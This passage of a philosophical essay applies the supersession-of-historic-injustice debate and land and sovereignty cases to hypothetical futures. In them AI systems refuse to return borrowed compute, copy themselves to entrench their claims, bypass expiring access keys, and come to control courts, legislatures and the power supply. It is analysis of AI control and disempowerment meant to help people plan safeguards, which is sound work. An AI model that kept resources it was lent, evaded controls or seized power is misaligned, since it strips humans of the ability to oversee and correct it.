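Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania became independent after the First World War. In 1920 Soviet Russia signed peace treaties with all three, renouncing any claim to their territory. The Soviet Union nevertheless occupied and annexed them in 1940. It lost them to Germany a year later, reconquered them and governed them until 1991.

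The United States refused to recognise the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states, and Baltic diplomats kept offices open in Washington for half a century on behalf of governments that no longer existed. Other countries, including Sweden, accepted the annexation. When the three states broke away, they claimed to be restoring their old sovereignty instead of founding new states. In a footnote, Waldron quotes the legal scholar Benedict Kingsbury as saying that other states' attitudes to this claim "varied sharply".

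The Soviet collapse explains the timing of the Baltic states' independence much better than outside recognition of their right to it. Ukraine and Kazakhstan also became independent in 1991, without fifty years of support for an earlier statehood. The old Baltic claim mattered more for what happened after independence, above all to the people who had settled there under Soviet rule.

Ethnic Estonians fell from 88 per cent of Estonia's population in 1934 to about 62 per cent in 1989, and Latvians made up barely half of Latvia's. Because Estonia and Latvia were restored states, they gave automatic citizenship only to people who had been citizens in 1940 and their descendants. New states might have given it to everyone living there. About a third of Estonia's residents and slightly fewer of Latvia's were left without citizenship and had to pass tests in language and other subjects to get it.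 Lithuania, where far fewer outsiders had settled, offered citizenship to all permanent residents.

Soviet-era settlers in Estonia and Latvia mostly kept their homes and jobs, although many chose to emigrate. Russia withdrew its troops by 1994. Latvia also made some soldiers' families leave. In 2003 the European Court of Human Rights found that it had violated the rights of an officer's wife, who had lived there since she was a month old, and of her daughter. Naturalisation, emigration and deaths have reduced the number of people without citizenship to less than a tenth of the population in each country, and both countries now grant citizenship to most children born to non-citizens.

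The Baltic cases are the best evidence that a claim to self-government can survive a large change in population. They also show how newcomers can be excluded when the earlier people recover exclusive control. A settler's daughter born in Riga in 1985 had done nothing wrong, but at 18 she couldn't vote in parliamentary elections unless she had naturalised. Locke's argument supported the Latvians' right to throw off Soviet rule, but it didn't clearly give them a right to govern her without giving her a vote. AI minds that came into existence after year 20 could make the same complaint if humans regained control and excluded them.

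### What made the difference

| Claimants | Protest | Written title or promise | Surviving institutions | Outside recognition | People relying on the new order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oneidas | Petitions, then lawsuits | Federal treaty | Tribal government | Federal treaty and recognition | Almost everyone in the area | No sovereignty over plots they bought back |
| Cayugas | Lawsuit in 1980 | Federal treaty | Tribal government | United States joined their lawsuit | Tens of thousands of landowners | Neither land nor damages |
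| Creeks | Refused to cede land in the 1890s | Treaties and a land grant | Government, courts and police | Federal treaties, though federal lawyers backed Oklahoma | Most of Tulsa | Reservation survives |
| Greek Cypriots | Continuous | Registered titles | Republic of Cyprus | Almost every state | Refugees and settlers | Title survives, with little return |
| Ngāi Tahu | From 1849 | Treaty and deeds of sale | Tribe and tribal board | Tribunal set up by the Crown | Most South Islanders | Apology, money and some land |
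| Baltic states | Exiles and diplomats | Treaties of 1920 | Diplomatic offices abroad | United States and others | Over a third of residents in Estonia and Latvia | Independence |

All of these claimants had something in writing, which may be why anyone listened to them but can't explain why some did better than others. Peoples with no documents rarely appear in the law reports, and peoples who didn't survive as a group never do, so these six disputes probably make old claims look more durable than they are.

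Protest seems to keep a claim from lapsing, but it doesn't seem to be enough to win it. Ngāi Tahu protested for a century before getting even a poor settlement, and the Cayugas lost although a judge had excused their delay. Institutions matter partly because somebody has to receive whatever is returned, but they needn't be the original ones. The Qing dynasty leased Hong Kong's New Territories to Britain for 99 years in 1898 and fell in 1912, but the People's Republic of China got them back on schedule in 1997. It also got Hong Kong Island, which China had ceded permanently, because Britain didn't think the colony could survive without the leased land and couldn't have defended it against China.

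Power also explains why recognition did more for the Baltic states than for Greek Cypriots. The Soviet Union collapsed, but the Turkish army is still in northern Cyprus, even though almost every state refuses to recognize the government there.

The number of people who had come to rely on the new order mainly affected what the claimants could recover. No court or government expelled most of the people who had settled on the disputed land. The judges who protected those people cited their expectations and the risk of disruption, and rarely asked whether they needed the land or whether the claimants had a fair share. The decisions therefore support Loewe's argument from legitimate expectations more than they support the argument about the waterhole.

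Humanity might be better placed than the Cayugas on this point. Taking back a farm usually means removing a farmer, but a data centre that trades shares can change hands without anyone losing a home. Machines that run AI minds are more like the houses in Cyprus. In history B, a judge who followed the *Cayuga* majority might still refuse to return the 50 units, since pensions, hospitals and food supplies could all depend on them, and might then refuse compensation for the 1,000 unit-years as well.

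### Courts that belong to one side

None of these outcomes settles what was just. A single vote decided both *McGirt* and whether the Cayugas would get $248 million. If either vote had gone the other way, the law might have been different, but the wrongs of the 1790s and the 1830s would have been the same. Whether a lawsuit succeeds therefore doesn't show whether supersession has taken place.

The larger difficulty is that most of these claimants could appeal to somebody outside the dispute, or at least partly independent of it. Greek Cypriots went to judges in Strasbourg, Baltic diplomats had offices in Washington, and the Creeks could appeal from Oklahoma to the federal courts. Gorsuch argued in *McGirt* that if states could reduce reservations, tribes' rights would depend on the neighbours perhaps least willing to respect them. If AI systems controlled every government by year 40, humanity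 would have no foreign state to host its diplomats.

Ngāi Tahu's case shows that a claimant can sometimes succeed without outside help, because the Crown created a tribunal to judge its own conduct. But Māori could vote, had held reserved seats in Parliament since 1867 and could march on it, as thousands did in 1975, the year the Tribunal was founded. People in history C would have no votes with which to demand a tribunal. The rule in *McGirt* wouldn't protect them for long either. Under that rule a promise binds only until the legislature clearly revokes it, and in history C the AI systems would control the legislature.

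## Does the prospect of fading give humanity a reason to act early?

If AI systems may come to control every court and legislature, anyone with a claim against those systems has a reason to press it soon. Supersession seems to add another reason, since the right itself may weaken. But the same prospect gives a wrongdoer a reason to keep what it took until the claim weakens.

### A reward for holding on

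Moral hazard is an incentive to do wrong because a rule will later protect what the wrongdoer gained. According to Waldron, many people who consider his thesis object that it creates this incentive. The objection can seem remote when the wrong is 150 years old, but it seemed much less so in his 2004 paper, which discussed Israeli settlements that were still being built. He thought that the settlers expected their presence to become more legitimate with time, and that their opponents wanted to stop them quickly because they feared it would.

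His main reply is that the thesis doesn't change what people should do at the time of the wrong. Nobody should commit an injustice, others should stop it if they can, and if they fail they should reverse it immediately. The chance that its result will become just in several decades is "not even the scintilla of a reason" for leaving the injustice in place. So in year 20 of history B, the AI systems couldn't defend their refusal to return the 50 units by predicting that they would need some of those units in year 40.

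Waldron adds that foreseeable supersession may strengthen the case for acting promptly. Victims who can see that they will eventually lose their right may suffer and despair, which makes the injustice worse while it lasts. This is true, but this reason for urgency depends on what the victims know. People who had never heard of supersession would have less to despair about, but they could still lose just as many units through delay.

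A critic might accept that the thesis is true and still want everyone to deny it, so that wrongdoers couldn't count on it. Waldron compares this to hanging an innocent man to deter worse crimes. If the children at G's waterhole have a right to drink, nobody may turn them away to deter future invaders. He thinks we must do what justice requires in the new situation and "let the incentives fall out as they may".

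Waldron is right about the children, but not every deterrent harms innocent people. G could charge F's leaders for the water without sending any children west. Waldron wants the people responsible for ethnic cleansing to stand trial, so he doesn't object to deterrence itself. He also concedes in a footnote that his reply treats the demands of justice as fixed, rather than as something people might adjust to get a better system overall, and says there is perhaps more to say about that.

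### Judging a rule by what it encourages

Meyer and Waligore take up the possibility that Waldron's footnote leaves open. They suggest treating supersession as part of a public conception of justice, meaning principles that people know about and use to regulate their behaviour. Any such conception probably creates some moral hazard, but creating more than the alternatives can count against it. A research project at the University of Graz (2017 to 2022) started from a similar hypothesis, that the best version of the supersession thesis depends partly on how far each version encourages people to change circumstances unjustly.

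Climate policy is a real example of the danger. In the collection that Meyer and Waligore introduce, Truccone applies supersession to the carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can still safely emit. He argues that if industrialised countries used up so much of it that they couldn't meet their basic needs within their fair share, they might become entitled to more, and poorer countries to less. A government that expected this would have less reason to build clean power stations in time.

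An AI system could create needs much faster than a country can. Suppose it makes copies of itself that need 15 units, and runs them on units it should have returned. If every need counts equally, whatever its origin, and the system pays nothing for the units, copying lets it keep 15 units it would otherwise have to give up. A better rule would let the copies go on running, but require the system that made them to pay humans the full value of the 15 units and return them as soon as the need fell. The system would then gain nothing by copying. This rule also avoids Waldron's comparison with the hanged man, because only the wrongdoer pays.

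The rule fails if the wrongdoer has nothing left to pay with, so before the copying started, people would need to demand the kind of bond that Shulman and Bostrom discuss. That is a reason to act early even if no AI system has wronged anyone yet.

AI systems that had learned from most of what philosophers have written could easily plan to exploit the doctrine Waldron published in 1992, as few settlers in 1850 could have. But a company that copied its AI systems for ordinary business reasons would create the same needs without planning to. A charge on copying would discourage copying in both cases.

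### History B, year by year

How early the prospect of fading gives humanity reason to act depends on when the fading starts. Suppose that the AI minds' need rises by 3 units a year from zero in year 20, reaching the 60 units used in the year-40 calculation. In year *t*, the need is 3 × (*t* − 20). The AI systems hold 95 units and can return whatever they don't need, up to the 50 they borrowed. They can therefore return the smaller of 50 and 95 − 3 × (*t* − 20) units.

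Humans are 10 units short throughout, and the AI systems would owe them those 10 even without the loan, so the last column of the table shows what the loan adds.

| Year | AI need | Units they can return | Units superseded | What the loan adds to the 10 units due for need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| 35 | 45 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| 36 | 48 | 47 | 3 | 37 |
| 40 | 60 | 35 | 15 | 25 |
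| 45 | 75 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 48 | 84 | 11 | 39 | 1 |

In year 49, humans and AI minds together need 102 units, but only 100 exist. They then have to ration the units, and the old loan no longer affects who gets what.

People's right to get the units back therefore doesn't start to fade until year 35, fifteen years after the refusal. Before then, delay only deprives them of the use of the units. From then on, each year of delay reduces what they are entitled to by 3 units, and thirteen years remove almost everything that the loan added. It would be wrong to warn in year 30 that the right was already fading, but it would be a worse mistake to say in year 36 that there was no hurry.

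Steadily rising need also slightly reduces the compensation. The figure of 1,000 unit-years assumed that the AI systems had no right to any of the borrowed units before year 40. If their need passed 45 units in year 35 and kept growing, they were entitled to a few of those units in the last five years, so the debt is about 960 unit-years.

In History C, the AI systems bought none of their 95 units, so if their need follows the same path, the number they can return starts to fall in the first year. They could return 92 units in year 21 and 80 in year 25.

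People would have much less warning if need kept doubling, which is more likely for minds that are easy to copy. Suppose need was 1 unit in year 20 and doubled every three years. In history B, the AI systems could still return all 50 units in the middle of year 36, but none by the end of year 39. People who waited for clear evidence that their right was fading would have about three years to act on it.

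### Needs that would have come anyway

If the AI systems had repaid the loan on time, people might still be no better off in year 40. In the waterhole case, returning the waterhole promptly would have made no lasting difference, because G would have had to let F back in when the drought came.

The same would be true in history B if the AI minds' needs had grown regardless of who held the units. After repayment on time, humans would have 55 units in year 40, and AI minds would have 45 but need 60. Humans would have 40 units to spare and would owe the minds 15 of them, which would leave humans with 40 units and AI minds with 60. The division would be the same if the AI systems repaid in year 40, though prompt repayment would have given people twenty years' use of the units.

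Digital minds, however, can't run without hardware. If the AI systems had returned the 50 units in year 20, they would have had room only for minds that needed up to 45 units, unless they bought or rented more. Humans would then still have 55 units in year 40. The threshold falls in year 35 for the same reason. In that year the minds begin to need more than the 45 units the AI systems own, so any further minds have to run on borrowed units.

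So the prospect of fading is a strong reason to act early if the wrongful holding creates the need, and a weak one if the need would have arisen anyway. Humanity's case looks closer to the first kind than the drought does, because the AI systems' hold on the units makes room for the extra minds.

This also suggests a less disruptive remedy than immediate return. If a court couldn't settle the dispute in year 20, it could let the AI systems keep using the 50 units for ordinary work but forbid them to run new minds on those units. Courts often make orders like this to stop one side from changing the facts before judgment. The AI minds' need would then stay within the 45 units the systems had bought, and the right to all 50 would survive however long the case took.

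### Losing the power before the right

Any such order would need someone to enforce it. Suppose that after the refusal people still run enough of the electricity grid to make the AI systems comply, but lose this leverage in year 25. They would then have to act by year 25 to recover anything, even though their right to every borrowed unit does not start to fade until year 35.

The moral argument for acting early is that changing circumstances will alter who ought to have the units. The practical argument is that the holder will stop listening, and it would apply even if rights never faded. The moral argument requires evidence about needs and dependants, while the practical one requires evidence about who controls the power supply, the police and the courts. The practical argument is enough for someone deciding what to do in year 22, so learning that the right will start to fade in year 35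 adds very little.

Fading would matter again if people regained their power. The Baltic states waited half a century before the Soviet Union collapsed. If something similar restored human leverage in year 45, people could rightly demand only 20 units back, plus compensation for the earlier years.

Fading would also matter if the AI systems were honest. Systems that wanted to do the right thing wouldn't have to be forced to do it, in year 25 or any other year, but in year 45 they would correctly conclude that they should keep 30 of the 50 units. If AI systems behave well, humanity's prospects depend more on what its rights are and less on its power to enforce them, so the moral argument for acting early becomes more important.

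That argument applies only to getting the units back. If claims to other redress survive supersession, as Lambrecht and others argue, people would not lose their right to compensation and an apology by waiting. But if they have lost the power to insist on these, they may find them no easier to obtain than the units.

### Protest, terms and conditions

Objecting in writing is probably the easiest thing people can do early. In the disputes over land and sovereignty, protest helped preserve claims but rarely won them. An objection is most useful if it names the decision, the objectors and what they want back, and if the objectors keep copies that AI systems can't alter.

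Official channels for objections carry their own risk, which Sahoo (2026) calls "legitimacy laundering" in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. An institution sets up a register where people can contest its AI systems' decisions. The register makes the institution look accountable, so it can hand more decisions to AI with less resistance. People see that somebody has recorded and apparently reviewed their objections, but they don't notice that the reviewers are also AI systems or that almost no objection succeeds.

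Greek Cypriots faced a similar dilemma. Many feared that applying to the property commission in the north would help legitimise the occupation, although the European Court of Human Rights denied that it would. Refusing to use a channel is also risky, because the other side can claim that silence means acceptance. People could use the register while stating that they don't accept the authority behind it, much as a taxpayer can pay a disputed bill under protest and then sue.

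A useful channel would have a human reviewer who could suspend a decision, and it would publish how many objections succeed. Sahoo lists a fall in the number of objections among the signs that people are losing the ability to contest decisions or have come to see AI authority as normal.

Delegating for a fixed term is a stronger measure, but the loan in history B had a fixed term, and the AI systems could ignore it because keeping the machines required no action from them. A better agreement would make inaction favour the lender. For example, the machines might run only with access keys that expired in year 20 unless a human authority renewed them. To keep control, the AI systems would then have to bypass the keys as well as break the agreement. The expiry should transfer control without cutting the power, because patients and possibly AI minds would depend on the machines.

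Renewal can easily become a formality. Since 1689, the law that provides for discipline in the British army has run only for limited terms, originally a year and now up to five, so that no government can keep an army indefinitely without Parliament's agreement. Parliament has kept renewing it for more than three centuries. It can still refuse, a power it would have to fight for if the law were permanent, but a legislature that depended on AI systems for its budget and advice might find refusal unthinkable.

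Written conditions can prevent some of the disputes that arose in history B. A loan agreement could define what counts as return, to rule out offering forty-year-old chips. It could also name who receives the units if the lenders have died, and forbid the borrower to run new minds on them. The wording matters. The English and Maori texts of the Treaty of Waitangi differ on what the chiefs gave up, and New Zealanders still argue about it.

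Conditions can also stop lawful expectations from forming. Waldron thinks it especially important for governments to get things right from the start, since such expectations are hard to upset later. In the Communications Act of 1934, the US Congress tried to prevent them by providing that a broadcasting licence creates no right beyond its terms and period. But regulators renew nearly all of these licences, and buyers pay a lot for stations because they expect renewal. A clause like this gives a government a good legal answer to a disappointed holder, but it won't stop people from building their lives around what they hold.

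### Keeping people able to take over

Human skills affect both arguments for acting early. People who can run the grid can threaten to stop running it, and they can answer the objection that a human government couldn't keep the power on.

Sahoo models how institutions lose this capacity, defined as people's ability to contest and change what AI systems recommend. In the model, it falls each year by 8 per cent multiplied by the share of decisions that people delegate, and by another 9 per cent if they don't use it. If they delegate everything and never practise, they keep about 16 per cent of their original capacity after ten years. If they delegate half of the decisions and keep practising on the rest, they keep about 66 per cent.

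In Sahoo's simulations, capacity falls below the point of practical recovery after about 18 years if nobody intervenes. Measures such as objection registers delay this to about 25 years, and protected budgets for institutions that do long-term work delay it to about 38. The order of these results is more believable than the dates. The rates come partly from studies of manufacturing outsourcing and of skills lost through disuse, which may be a poor guide to governments in a world of advanced AI. The basic equation also has no term for relearning, so capacity can only stay level or fall. Some of the irreversibility is therefore built into the model.

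People do relearn abandoned skills. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly because an attack might disable satellite navigation. It could do this because books and teachers were still available. Relearning to run a power grid by hand would be much harder if the last people who had done it were dead and the grid had changed beyond recognition.

Sahoo proposes that only a supermajority should be able to change the protected budgets, and that people should deliberate on some important decisions themselves even when an AI system would be faster. Sahoo acknowledges that this is wasteful. The waste would be smaller if people aimed only to check AI systems' work. They would also need an organisation that could receive and manage 50 units.

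### Should AI systems own property?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, would reduce the danger of a wrongful taking by giving AI systems contract and property rights. They start from present law, under which AI systems own nothing and a company may switch off or retrain any system whose goals differ from the company's. A capable system therefore has reason to strike first, and so do the people who fear it. The proposed rights would give both sides something to lose by attacking.

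In a small model in the paper's appendix, if only one side attacks, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 2. Each round of honest trade gives each side 4, so three rounds are worth 12, more than the 10 from a successful attack. By the same reasoning, the AI systems in history B would return the 50 units in year 20 if they expected future business with humans to be worth more than the units.

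Owning property would also make AI systems answerable to courts, since a system that owns nothing and already expects people to switch it off has little to fear from a fine. Salib and Goldstein want the new rights to come with duties, such as disclosing how a system uses its computing power. They also argue against giving AI systems a right to reproduce. A limit on copying would keep the AI minds' need from growing beyond the 45 units in history B.

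The scheme depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they could for a long time. Even an AI system that did everything better than people might pay them to maintain its servers, if that let it save scarce chips for work it valued more. Salib and Goldstein concede that the argument fails if the system is short of energy, because people need energy too. The system would then do better to seize the power supply and let humans starve. The 100 units in the three histories are energy as well as computing capacity, so this exception could easily apply.

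Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that property rights could protect people even after their labour had become worthless. The other 49 US states could amend the constitution and confiscate everything in Alaska, which is worth about a trillion dollars. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody's property would feel safe afterwards. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave human owners alone, since confiscation would put their own property at risk. The argument requires AI power to grow gradually and to be spread over many systems, because a single system that had outgrown all the others could take their property without risking its own. In January 2026 Assadi put the chance of an explosive, software-driven acceleration in AI at 5 to 10 per cent.

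History gives some reason to doubt this protection. New Zealand's settlers could buy and sell land with confidence while Ngāi Tahu were losing almost all of theirs. Assadi argues that removing the Cherokees and other tribes hurt Americans badly, because other tribes then stopped trusting their offers. He thinks total expropriation is most likely when two societies without a shared legal system meet suddenly. But the Cherokees had treaties, a written constitution and an 1832 Supreme Court ruling in their favour, and the government removed them anyway, while white Americans' property remained secure. AI systems could likewise take humans' property and remain confident that their own was safe.

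Assadi expects alliances to include both humans and AI systems, which would make such a line hard to draw. Such alliances seem plausible while people and AI systems work in the same organisations, but less so once humans are a small group living on rents.

If secure property rights do protect people's last 5 units, they could also make it harder to recover the rest, because they protect whoever holds the title. In year 21 of history B, making the AI systems return the units would uphold property rights, since it would enforce a loan. By year 60 the systems might have sold the units to one another many times, and the latest buyers would see a recall as the kind of expropriation that Assadi says everyone fears. In history C, recognising the AI systems as owners would strengthen the lawful expectations that Loewe wants to protect.

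Salib and Goldstein would still rather grant AI systems the rights too early than too late, because an early grant would show that humans meant to cooperate. They consider the worry that it might create a point of no return, but answer that people would probably unite to withdraw the rights if AI systems did something terrifying, such as trying and failing to take over. That answer is reasonable for a sudden attack, but gradual disempowerment needn't include any such event, and the people who would have to withdraw the rights might have pensions that depended on those rights.

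Legislators could avoid much of this conflict by making AI systems' titles subject to claims that people had already registered. In many places, someone who buys land during a lawsuit over it is bound by the result if the suit appears in the public records. Under a similar rule, AI systems could own the 45 units they had bought fairly and trade them freely, while anyone who bought the other 50 would know they might have to give them back. This would work well in history B. In history C, the rules that shut people out of the bidding would probably shut them out of the register too, so people would have to set up the register before those rules came in.

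### What haste could cost

People could avoid any risk of non-payment by lending nothing, but they would miss the growth in output that AI brings. In the running example, output per unit grew thirtyfold in forty years, so by year 20 it would have reached about 5.5 times its starting level. Suppose that without AI it would have grown by only 3 per cent a year, reaching about 1.8 times its starting level by year 20. The 50 units would then produce 90 in year 20 if people had kept them and done without AI, and about 275 if people had lent them and got them back. Judged by output in that year alone, lending is the better choice if the chance of return is more than about a third.

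The calculation counts only output, and people might reasonably refuse to risk losing control on those odds. Still, it suggests that raising the chance that control is returned is usually worth more than refusing to delegate. A lock that expires in year 20 reduces output much less than twenty years of slower growth would.

Early measures could also wrong AI systems. If digital minds matter morally, a limit on copying restricts something important to them, and a badly designed expiry date could shut them down altogether. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could deter an attack with a system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. Such a system might preserve some human leverage after year 25, but using it to collect a debt would be reckless, since it could harm minds that had no part in the refusal. Salib and Goldstein say that they judge AI rights only by their effect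 on human safety, and that AI welfare may eventually matter too.

Haste could bring on the conflict that people want to avoid. Salib and Goldstein describe the situation once trade is possible as a stag hunt, a game in which each side would rather cooperate but will attack if it expects an attack. If both sides know that human leverage ends in year 25, people have a reason to force a confrontation in year 24, and the AI systems have a reason to prepare in year 23. Assadi adds that AI systems without rights would share a cause against humans, and points to slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people. Expiring terms and orders that preserve the status quo are safer in this respect than a sudden attempt to take everything back, because the AI systems can anticipate and plan around them.

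People would also be writing these rules without knowing much about the minds they applied to. Sahoo warns that the values people build into AI governance in 2026 may be out of date by 2050, when the systems that apply them could be too entrenched to change. Safeguards can go out of date too. If AI systems turned out to be persons, a permanent ban on their owning anything would resemble the rules of history C with the sides reversed. A permanent grant of ownership could be just as hard to undo if AI systems turned out not to be persons.

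Ignorance is therefore a better argument against permanent rules than against acting early. Keeping records, setting terms that expire and maintaining human skills all take resources, but they leave the decision open. If people got the 50 units back in year 20, they could still hand them over if they later decided that AI minds should have them, but if they waited until year 48 to reclaim them, they would have a right to only 11.
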